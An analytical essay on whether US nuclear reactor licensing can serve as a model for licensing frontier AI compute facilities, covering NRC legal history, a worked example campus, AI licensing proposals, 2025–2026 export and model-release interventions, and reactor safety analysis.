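# Nuclear reactor licensing as a model for licensing frontier AI compute facilities

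## What a reactor license is and what a compute facility license would be

A nuclear reactor license is written permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. A company needs one to build or run a power reactor in the United States. The license sets conditions on how the company runs the plant, what it may alter and who may operate the controls. Similarly, a company would need a compute facility license from a public agency to build or run a frontier compute facility, meaning a data center, or a group of linked ones, large enough to train or run the most capable AI models.

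No federal agency issues a comparable license for compute facilities. Data center builders already need building, air-quality and water permits, but these concern the structure and its surroundings, and the officials who grant them do not ask what the computers will calculate. Various proposals to license AI would change this, and some use nuclear power as the precedent. In both industries, a few companies build enormous, expensive sites that generate or use about as much electricity as a city. But a reactor does one thing for forty years or more, while a compute facility runs whatever software its users load, on equipment that goes out of date in a few years.

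### The NRC and its legal test

Congress opened nuclear power to commerce with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. According to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), critics in the 1960s charged that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, siting and the environment were too weak, and by 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two tasks belonged in different agencies. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split the AEC, on October 11 of that year. According to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy, the NRC opened on January 19, 1975, alongside a research and development agency that merged into the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC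 was given no authority over defense nuclear facilities, as it explains in *Governing Legislation*. A government that wants both to lead the world in AI and to license it could repeat the AEC's difficulty if it gives both jobs to one office.

The NRC's legal test is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". Section 182a of the 1954 Act requires the agency to find, before it lets a reactor operate, that operation will provide "adequate protection" to the health and safety of the public. "Reasonable assurance" comes from the agency's own regulations and describes how sure it must be. Section 182a sets no numerical standard for "adequate", and the courts have had to work out what the word implies.

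An early dispute concerned how certain of a reactor's safety the AEC had to be before construction. In 1956 it let the Power Reactor Development Company start building a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers had been noncommittal at best. Three labor unions objected that the AEC had to be as certain of safety before construction as before operation. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that a construction permit required only reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk, and that the AEC could leave the definitive finding until it had the final design. "Reasonable assurance" therefore requires more evidence at the end of construction than at the start,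 and the builder bears the risk of failing the later test.

Another dispute was over whether the NRC could consider cost when setting safety requirements. In 1985 it adopted a rule on backfits, which are new or changed requirements for plants that already have a license. Under the rule, it weighed the cost of many backfits against their benefit. The federal appeals court in Washington threw the rule out in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). Judge Mikva's opinion divides the NRC's powers into two tiers. The NRC must determine which precautions a plant needs for adequate protection and impose them regardless of cost. It may also require improvements beyond that level, and for those it may use a strict cost-benefit analysis. The judge added that adequate protection "is not absolute protection", so a reactor can meet the standard and still pose some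 risk.

Under 10 CFR 50.57, *Issuance of operating license*, the NRC must find that the company has substantially completed the plant in line with its permit, that the company is technically and financially qualified, and that there is reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, shows the same test in Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that the NRC completed in March 2026. The NRC must still make this finding before it issues a license, although its mission statement has changed. *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, from World Nuclear News, reports that in January 2025 the agency dropped the phrase "reasonable assurance" from the statement, which now speaks of "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

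A statute on compute facilities could copy the legal test for a reactor license in one line, but for reactors that test gets its meaning from decades of detailed rules. *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (National Academies, 2023) observed that the NRC had tailored those rules to light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, and that some may be inappropriate or inapplicable for other designs. Since some of the rules may not fit even a reactor with a different coolant, a compute regulator should expect to reuse the legal test but almost none of the rules behind it.

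### The life of a reactor license

A construction permit lets a company build a reactor before the NRC has approved the final design. The company writes a safety analysis report describing the plant, the accidents it has considered and the proof that the plant withstands them, and keeps the final version up to date. An operating license lets the company load fuel and run the reactor, at first for up to forty years. A combined license gives both permissions at once, provided the finished plant passes a list of inspections and tests. The license includes technical specifications, which are operating limits the company cannot change alone. Some of these, called limiting conditions for operation, set the minimum equipment or performance the plant needs to keep running, and the actions and deadlines that apply if it falls short. The company writes a 50.59 evaluation, named after a section of the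 regulations, to determine whether a change needs NRC approval first. That approval is called a license amendment. The NRC can also impose a new requirement on a plant that already has its license, which is called a backfit. The people who work the controls need separate operator licenses. A renewed license extends the term, and the NRC terminates the license once the company has decommissioned the site.

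Most of these instruments belong to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. The National Academies found that every US power reactor except the newest two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, got its license under Part 50. Combined licenses belong to Part 52. Both parts are in force, and applicants can now also use Part 53, which the NRC wrote for reactors of any type. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed revising nearly every stage from design approval to decommissioning. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) said the final version was expected in December. Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that a narrower rule, which has just become final, lets applicants support a commercial application with test data from reactors that the Energy and War Departments have demonstrated.

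### What a frontier compute facility contains

Most of the money in a frontier compute facility goes into accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Google installs its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium chips, while many other owners buy graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. No single chip can train a frontier model, so technicians mount the accelerators in racks and connect them with a fast network, which lets the chips exchange partial results throughout a calculation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, lists coordinating hundreds of thousands of accelerators among the unsolved engineering problems of the largest clusters. It also expects those clusters to span several data centers, possibly far apart, so a single site may hold only part of a cluster.

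The rest of the plant supplies power and removes heat. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, distinguishes IT power, which feeds the computing hardware, from total facility power, which also covers cooling and other overhead. Across the 99 sites in its database, it estimates that overhead adds 20 to 50 percent to IT power, and that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The seven US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's building program, show the usual choices. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists at least three that will burn natural gas on site to avoid the queue for a grid connection, and at least six with closed-loop liquid cooling, which does not evaporate water.

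The facility's activity at any moment depends on its workload, the software then running. In a training run, the accelerators process a very large amount of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the model performs well. The result is a file that the developer can copy to another site. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question or write a program. The same accelerators can do either job, and an operator can switch them from one to the other without altering the building. A site can also run many workloads in parallel or divide its machines among several users, as Epoch AI points out in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

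Responsibility can also be divided. The owner pays for the hardware, the cloud operator runs it and rents out its capacity, and the model developer decides what to train and whom to serve. Google fills all three roles when it trains its Gemini models on its own chips. At Stargate, according to Epoch AI's account of the 2025 announcements, SoftBank will own the hardware at two sites and Oracle at the other five, and all seven will serve OpenAI. The NRC defines a licensee as the person "authorized to conduct activities under a license". At a Stargate site, OpenAI conducts the activities that matter most for AI risk on hardware that another company owns.

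### The example campus

The example campus is a hypothetical site for trying out each instrument of reactor licensing. The assumptions in the table are round numbers, and the other entries are calculated from them. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Utilization is the share of an accelerator's peak speed that a training run achieves after losing time to faults and waiting for data.

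| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 1 gigawatt (GW) | Assumption |
| Power per accelerator, including cooling | 2 kilowatts (kW) | Assumption |
| Number of accelerators | 500,000 | 1 GW ÷ 2 kW |
| Halls | 8 equal halls | Assumption |
| Size of each hall | 62,500 accelerators, 125 megawatts | Campus ÷ 8 |
| Construction time | 12 months | Assumption |
| Service life of a hall's equipment | 4 years | Assumption |
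| Interval between re-equipped halls | 6 months | 48 months ÷ 8 |
| Peak speed per accelerator | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | Assumption |
| Utilization | 40% | Assumption |
| Delivered speed of the campus | 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second | 500,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 |
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations | 200,000 seconds, about 2.3 days | 10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10²⁰) |
| Training run of 10²⁷ operations | 2 million seconds, about 23 days | 10²⁷ ÷ (5 × 10²⁰) |

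The campus would rank among the largest sites of late 2026. Epoch AI's November ranking has Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, then Colossus 2 with 946 and Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. If overhead adds 20 percent to IT power, the campus's assumed 1 GW of total power leaves about 830 megawatts for computing, nearly the same as Abilene. The campus would not stay near the top for long, since the record for a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

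The assumed chips are also consistent with current hardware. Analysts often measure computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The example campus has 1.25 million H100-equivalents on one gigawatt. Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.8 million per gigawatt for Abilene at full size (1.0 million on 1.2 GW) and about 2.2 million per gigawatt for all seven Stargate sites (20 million on 9 GW), so the example lies between the two. The smaller training run would take about three and a half days at Abilene's density and a little over one day at the planned Stargate average. The assumption of 2 kW per accelerator may become outdated sooner. IFP's projection for 2030 is a million accelerators on five gigawatts, or 5 kW each, so the same hall may later hold fewer, larger chips.

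Twelve months is a fast schedule. Builders broke ground at Abilene in the second quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI projected completion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites generally take under two years to go from empty land to operation. By default, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the first computing, so the example campus would need its last roof by about the seventh month. The fast schedule makes the campus a stricter test, because a licensing procedure that can keep up with it can also keep up with a slower builder.

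### Why the figures matter for a licensing calendar

Training runs leave a regulator the least time to act. If the whole campus were used only for runs of 10²⁶ operations, it could finish about 158 a year, or about 39 between an inspector's quarterly visits. Approving each run would take three times as long as the run itself if each approval took a week. Runs of 10²⁷ operations would give the regulator more time, because the campus could finish only about 16 a year. In a single hall, such a run would take about 185 days, which is roughly how long the owner waits between re-equipping one hall and the next.

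If a review of new equipment takes longer than that six-month interval, it will overlap with the next hall's review. (All eight halls open within the same year, so the owner would have to replace the equipment in some of them early or late in the first round to reach a steady rhythm.) Over forty years, the initial term of a reactor license, the owner would re-equip halls about 80 times in total, and the new machines would differ greatly from the old. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, a hall re-equipped after four years would do almost four times the work in the same building, on the same power supply.

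The Power Reactor Development Company applied for a reactor construction permit in January 1956, and the Supreme Court settled the dispute over it in June 1961, five years and five months later. This was the AEC's first contested license and should not be treated as typical, but the wait was longer than the assumed service life of every accelerator on the example campus.

Idle hardware is also expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The hardware for the example campus, with about 0.83 GW of server power, would cost about $25 billion. If that cost is spread evenly over four years, each month the finished campus waits for permission to start costs about half a billion dollars.

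## Choosing what to license: the building, the operator, the training run or the model

Anyone drafting a compute license must first decide what the license attaches to. The NRC has long licensed a named company to run a particular reactor at a particular site, and now does so under Parts 50, 52 and 53. The wider revision it proposed in July 2026 is not yet final. One license can cover the company, the building, the machine and the activity because at a reactor they stay together. The radioactive fuel remains on the site, and the company that holds the license also runs the controls. If an inspector finds a fault, the NRC knows which company must correct it and which machine to shut down.

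Cloud computing separates the building, the operator, the training run and the model. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) describes how OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer west of Des Moines, Iowa, which Microsoft had built for OpenAI's exclusive use. Data centers in several countries then ran the finished model for customers. A license for the Iowa building would have named Microsoft, although OpenAI decided what to train there. Regulators also could not have used that license to control GPT-4 once a copy of the weights left Iowa, and Microsoft called moving weights across borders "currently trivial".

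More than one company may be responsible for the building, as at the Stargate sites. The law firm Kelley Drye adds in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* that other companies may guard it or protect its networks and software. A drafter could therefore attach the license to the building, its operator, each large training run, or each finished model.

### What the proposals would license

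Microsoft proposed licensing both models and data centers in May 2023. A week earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress to license the most capable models, and Microsoft endorsed the idea along with a new agency to carry it out. It argued that enforcement would have to reach the data centers where companies develop and run those models, so their operators should need licenses too. An applicant would have to show adequate cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly compliance with export controls. Once licensed, the operator would have four continuing duties:

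- protect the models from attack, and exchange intelligence about threats with the developer and the regulator;
- know who the customers are where a use is sensitive, and possibly report any computing job large enough to be a major training run;
- help the government enforce export controls;
- keep the ability to intervene in AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, in case the controls in the application itself fail.

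Microsoft drew its precedents for this license from telecommunications and banking. Banks, for example, must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. None of the four duties requires the operator to judge whether a model is safe. The separate model license would cover safety by requiring the developer to announce large training runs in advance, assess the risks, and let internal and outside experts test the model before release. The plan left important details open, including the threshold for a license and which company should collect data on customers.

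*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concentrated on the developer. Among several ways to enforce safety standards, it considered licensing the deployment of frontier models and "potentially" their development. A development license would apply earlier, at training. The case for it follows from two problems the paper identifies: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and models can spread quickly. If someone steals the weights before release, a regulator that acts only at release is too late. The paper did not commit to licensing. It also considered a supervisory authority that would require no permission beforehand but would penalize companies for breaking the standards.

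*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the most detailed procedure, adapted from the Federal Aviation Administration's method of certifying aircraft types. It would apply to any model whose planned training exceeds a large compute threshold. Before training, the developer would need a Training Authorization. To get one, it would submit the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, and proof of agreed safety and security measures. While the regulator monitored the training, the two sides would draw up a Certification Basis, which lists the requirements for legal deployment. The developer would also plan experiments to show that the model meets each requirement, then run them after training. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating where and how the developer may use it, with instructions for keeping it safe.

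That timetable assumes long training runs. The example campus would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2.3 days, which leaves little time to negotiate requirements during training. The two sides would therefore have to agree on them in advance, probably for a whole series of models.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would license training runs and use data centers to detect unlicensed ones. Developers would at first only notify the government of large runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plants already do, and eventually obtain approval. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymized reports of how much computing took place. Belfield also describes sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time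 may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. A company that refused to take part could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

Microsoft and *Certified Safe* took their models mainly from industries other than nuclear power, and most academic work that uses the nuclear comparison is about weapons and international agreements. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four groups: the early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The last group is fairly new, and Hatz cites only about seven works in discussing it.

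Those works treat the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints. Several recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate, and some ask developers to show that risks stay below preset limits. Others discuss nuclear liability law and accident reporting. Hatz finds the group "quite optimistic" that domestic AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. But the review included only works that explicitly use the nuclear domain to make recommendations for AI, so it was likely to find people who think the comparison useful. As Hatz summarizes them, these works deal mostly with what a regulator should do, and much less with what a license should attach to.

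Hatz's main conclusion is that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly. It can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and show which policies will fail when transferred. For example, researchers who had given up on verifying software turned to controlling chips, much as nuclear inspectors control uranium. Hatz reports two limits that Sastry and colleagues saw in this comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and nuclear technology has no equivalent to releasing a trained model's weights. A facility license shares the second limit because it can control the equipment that makes a model, but not copies of the model elsewhere.

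### Export authorizations for data centers

The US government used its export rules to create something close to a license for AI data centers. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024), in October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created an authorization that would let approved data centers obtain advanced American chips more quickly. When reviewing an operator, the bureau could require details of its customers, technology security and compliance procedures. The host country also had to give the US government assurances about the technology it received. The review therefore covered several of the duties Microsoft had listed, but its purpose was to keep chips and computing power away from adversaries, and it did not test whether the models were safe.

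In January 2025, as part of the much larger AI diffusion rule, the bureau split the authorization into a Universal Validated End User authorization and a National one. The Universal authorization let a company from the United States or certain partner countries build data centers anywhere except in countries under an arms embargo, without applying again for each one. This was an entity-based license, meaning that it covered the company as a whole. Such a license avoids repeated reviews, but the government loses the chance to examine each site, which the NRC has with every reactor.

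The diffusion rule licensed companies for their data centers and also required licenses to export some model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes this as a new control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers had not published them. The rule defined these models by an adjustable compute threshold, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation.

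The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but *New BIS License Types* (2025), an official notice to exporters, gave May 16 as the compliance date for most provisions. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The Trump administration promised a replacement, although Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described its form and timing as unclear. The rule is therefore evidence that the government could write a license for data center operators, but not much evidence of how well one would work. A campus in the United States would not have needed either authorization, since the rule governed exports.

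### Model licensing in practice in 2026

The US government's interventions in 2026 targeted models. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2 that remains in force, President Trump told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have required licensing unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorized it.

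Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted models in another way, by sending Anthropic a letter that required a license before any foreign national could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, and they returned on July 1. The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who sends a question to Fable receives only an answer, not the weights, and the department's export bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. According to the essay, this argument is weak because the rules already exclude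 programs in machine-readable form, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from them.

Then, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

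Critics on both the left and the right regard the result as de facto licensing. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion. Their evidence is mainly two cases, and in one of them OpenAI agreed to the government's request. But it did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, which very likely influenced its decision.

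If this is licensing, it lacks most of what makes reactor licensing workable. An applicant for a reactor license can read the rules, and the unions that opposed the Power Reactor Development Company's permit could challenge it in court. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but did not publish it, and in October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the action against Anthropic for coming after release and following no agreed threshold for danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part in the voluntary framework, or that its criteria might be too narrow.

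The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. A model license would also have to survive constitutional challenges. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections. A license that covered only a facility's physical security, chips and electricity would probably raise fewer constitutional problems.

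### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

A license may keep new competitors out, because large firms can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over more revenue than small ones can. The suspicion that a license would protect large firms is stronger for AI because leading companies asked for licensing. Microsoft already owned data centers of the kind it wanted the government to license. *Frontier AI Regulation* had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to the paper their employers did not necessarily endorse it.

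Belfield replies that a compute threshold spares small firms. Only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. Microsoft adds that any operator that met the technical standards could get the license it proposes, including a developer with its own data center, and that developers could choose among several licensed suppliers.

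Belfield's reply depends on the threshold rising as computing becomes cheaper. He was writing in 2024, when 10²⁶ operations marked the largest runs. The example campus's hardware costs $25 billion and lasts four years, which works out to about $17 million a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations there would use only about $40 million worth of hardware, which a well-funded start-up could afford. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, it would gradually cover the firms that Belfield meant to leave alone. Raising it would protect them, but would not help a new company that wanted to compete at the frontier and could not buy enough chips until it had a license.

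Secret criteria could favor particular companies even more directly. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. That danger has little to do with company size. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce it.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Most of the proposals use compute to decide which models need attention, while acknowledging that it is an imperfect guide. Better algorithms and data let a developer achieve more with the same number of operations, and some dangerous systems need little computing. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it to find highly toxic molecules. They exclude such narrow systems from their definition of frontier AI and would leave them to more targeted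 laws.

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but often discovers what a model can do only afterwards. Belfield therefore uses the threshold to decide which runs to examine more closely, and relies on tests to judge danger. Microsoft suggested starting with compute and moving to a threshold based on capabilities as soon as possible. The 2026 executive order uses a capability threshold for cyber capabilities. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they require an existing model, so they can hardly determine when a developer needs permission to train one.

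This reply is convincing for training licenses, but it conflicts with the previous objection. A low threshold burdens more small firms, while a high one misses more models that achieve dangerous capabilities efficiently. No single threshold avoids both problems, but a regulator could reduce them by requiring a brief notification at a low threshold and a full review at a much higher one, with capability tests for models that raise concern.

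### What each choice would cover at the example campus

Suppose an investment company owns the example campus, a cloud company operates it, one developer rents six of the eight halls, and smaller customers share the other two. These arrangements are assumptions, like the campus's other figures. The table shows how much of the activity each kind of license would cover.

| License attached to | Holder | What it would cover | What it would miss |
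|---|---|---|---|
| The building | Investment company | Physical security, the number of accelerators, the power supply | The developer's choice of what to train; copies of models elsewhere |
| The operator | Cloud company | Security, customers' identities and the amount of computing each one uses | Whether a model is dangerous; the part of a run that takes place with another operator |
| The training run | Developer | Runs above the threshold, including those spread over several sites | Smaller runs; models trained elsewhere and brought to the campus |
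| The model | Developer | The capabilities of a finished model, wherever it was trained | Theft during training; a model used only inside the company, if the license applies at release |

The building license is the most like a reactor license, but the licensee here would be a company that may know little about AI. The operator is better placed to stop a job and can tell customers apart, but its records would still be incomplete. If the developer divided a run of 10²⁶ operations equally between the campus and another operator's similar site, each operator would see only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a job lasting about 28 hours if it used the whole campus. Neither would know that the run had reached the threshold. The problem will grow if training runs outgrow single sites. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations possible by 2030, which would take the campus almost 13 years to complete alone.

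A training license makes the developer responsible for adding up the parts, since only the developer is sure to know about all of them. But a dishonest developer could fail to apply, and the regulator would then need the operators' records to find out. Neither a training license nor an operator license would prevent harm from a model whose weights are already public, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If a customer loaded such a model in one of the shared halls, an operator license could require the cloud company to know who the customer was, but anyone with enough hardware could run the same model elsewhere.

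The most practical arrangement is therefore to license the cloud company for the site and require the developer to get separate permission for its largest runs and most capable models. The cloud company could refuse to start a large job until the developer showed that permission, much as Microsoft proposed. Reactor licensing is a more useful model for the cloud company's license than for the developer's permission. The cloud company has a fixed site, equipment to maintain and staff on duty, whereas the danger from the developer's work lies in software that can change or leave the campus in a day.

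## Describing the hazard: reactor safety analysis and its missing counterpart for AI

A regulator needs to know what could go wrong at a compute site before it can set license conditions, whoever holds the license. A reactor company explains this in a safety analysis report, submitting a preliminary version to get a construction permit and a final version to get an operating license. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, describes the final report as an essential part of the licensing basis, meaning the information and commitments the license is based on.

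The later instruments all refer back to this report. The limits in the technical specifications come from its analyses. A 50.59 evaluation compares a planned change with the plant as the report describes it. When the company applies to renew its license, it has to consider how the equipment described in the report will age.

The rule on the safety analysis report's contents, 10 CFR 50.34, is in force, and most of it dates from 1968, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The July proposal would remove some wording that fits only water-cooled reactors. The NRC issued a narrower final rule on government-demonstrated reactors in October 2026.

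### How a company builds the analysis

The analysis starts with the radioactive material in the core. When uranium atoms split, they leave fission products such as iodine-131 and caesium-137. Engineers can use the reactor's power and how long it has run to calculate how much of each the core holds. Fission products also keep producing heat after the reactor shuts down, at about 6 percent of full power at first and 0.5 percent after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,400 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts at first and 17 after a day. If nothing carries this heat away, the fuel melts.

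Three barriers separate the fission products from the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. The company describes each barrier, what could breach it and which equipment protects it.

The company then lists the design basis accidents, which the plant must be able to withstand. Typical entries are a broken cooling pipe, a broken steam line and the sudden ejection of a control rod. Applicants have traditionally taken the list from chapter 15 of the NRC's review manual, which the agency wrote for large water-cooled reactors.

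Engineers analyze these accidents with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They rely only on "safety-related" equipment, which must meet stricter quality standards, and they assume one such component fails when the plant needs it. They then compare the results with fixed limits. Under the current rules, for example, the hottest fuel tube must stay below 2,200°F after a cooling pipe breaks.

The company also calculates what would happen if much of this protection failed. It assumes that a large part of the core melts, then works out how much radioactive material would leak from the plant and reach people nearby. A person at the edge of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that the company controls, must not receive more than 25 rem in any two-hour period. That is about forty times the average American's yearly dose. The NRC uses 25 rem only as a reference value for judging designs,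 and does not regard it as an acceptable dose for the public. The calculation works because no accident can release more radioactive material than the core contains.

### The 2026 proposal to define design basis events

The current rules use the term "design basis event" to decide which equipment is safety-related, but the general definitions in 10 CFR 50.2 do not explain how to choose the events. The July proposal would sort them by frequency. A design basis event would be an initiating event, such as a pipe break, whose frequency is at or above a "determinate, data-backed threshold". A less frequent event would count as "beyond design basis" if it was still credible or if a regulation specifically required companies to consider it. The threshold figures would go into separate guidance, not the rule itself.

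At a public meeting in August, the NRC said companies would keep the pessimistic methods for design basis events. For events beyond the design basis, they could assume realistic conditions and count on all equipment that the event itself had not disabled. They could ignore anything rarer unless a regulation required them to analyze it, as one does for a total loss of alternating-current power.

The new definitions would bind only applicants who file at least 180 days after the final rule takes effect. That rule may come later than December. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commissioners might not review it until early 2027. If they adopt it, reactor safety analysis will rely even more on knowing how often things go wrong.

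### Calculating how often a core would melt

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be. Analysts multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each line of defense then fails. The table shows one sequence, in which a plant loses power from the grid, using round numbers assumed for illustration.

| Step | Assumed figure | Frequency of the sequence so far |
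|---|---|---|
| The grid connection fails | 0.03 per year | 3 × 10⁻² per year |
| Both emergency diesel generators fail | 0.002 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The steam-driven cooling pump fails | 0.1 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The crew cannot restore power before the fuel overheats | 0.3 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ (core damage) |
| The containment fails early | 0.1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ (large early release) |

This sequence would damage the core about once in 560,000 years. In a real assessment, analysts can take the initiating event's frequency from operating records, such as those used in Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023).

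The generators are harder to assess. If each fails 3 percent of the time and the failures are unrelated, both will fail 0.09 percent of the time. The table uses 0.2 percent because bad fuel, a maintenance error or a flood could disable both at once. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators.

Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences gives the plant's core damage frequency. To judge whether it is low enough, the NRC uses safety goals it adopted in 1986. For people who live near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. A similar goal covers fatal cancers. Accidents of all kinds kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first goal limits the risk to about 5 in 10 million a year.

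Since deaths are hard to predict, the NRC uses two simpler benchmarks for water-cooled reactors: core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release no more than once in 100,000. If such a release gave a nearby resident a 3 percent chance of dying, their yearly risk would be 3 in 10 million, which meets the goal. An appendix to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) derives the NRC's figures. The sequence in the table would use up 1.8 percent of each benchmark. Core damage may be the wrong measure for new designs, since some use fuel that is already molten. The NRC's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide from August, describes broader measures.

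The totals deserve some caution. Five power reactor cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in very roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the NRC's benchmark, although four of the five reactors were outside its jurisdiction. Risk assessment has a better record of finding weak points than of estimating totals. The first full assessment, which the NRC published in 1975, identified small leaks and operator errors as important causes of accidents. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island four years later.

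### Why the method does not carry over to compute

A data center has ordinary hazards, such as diesel fuel and high-voltage equipment, which existing permits and codes address. The hazards that lead people to propose an AI license come from the software. One hall of the example campus could forecast the weather in the morning and in the afternoon run AI agents that look for security flaws. An inspector would see the same 62,500 accelerators using the same 125 megawatts both times.

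The hardware limits how many copies of a model can run at once. Assuming each copy needs eight accelerators, the whole campus could run 62,500. A regulator could use that figure much as the NRC uses a reactor's power level, but could not tell from it what each copy can do.

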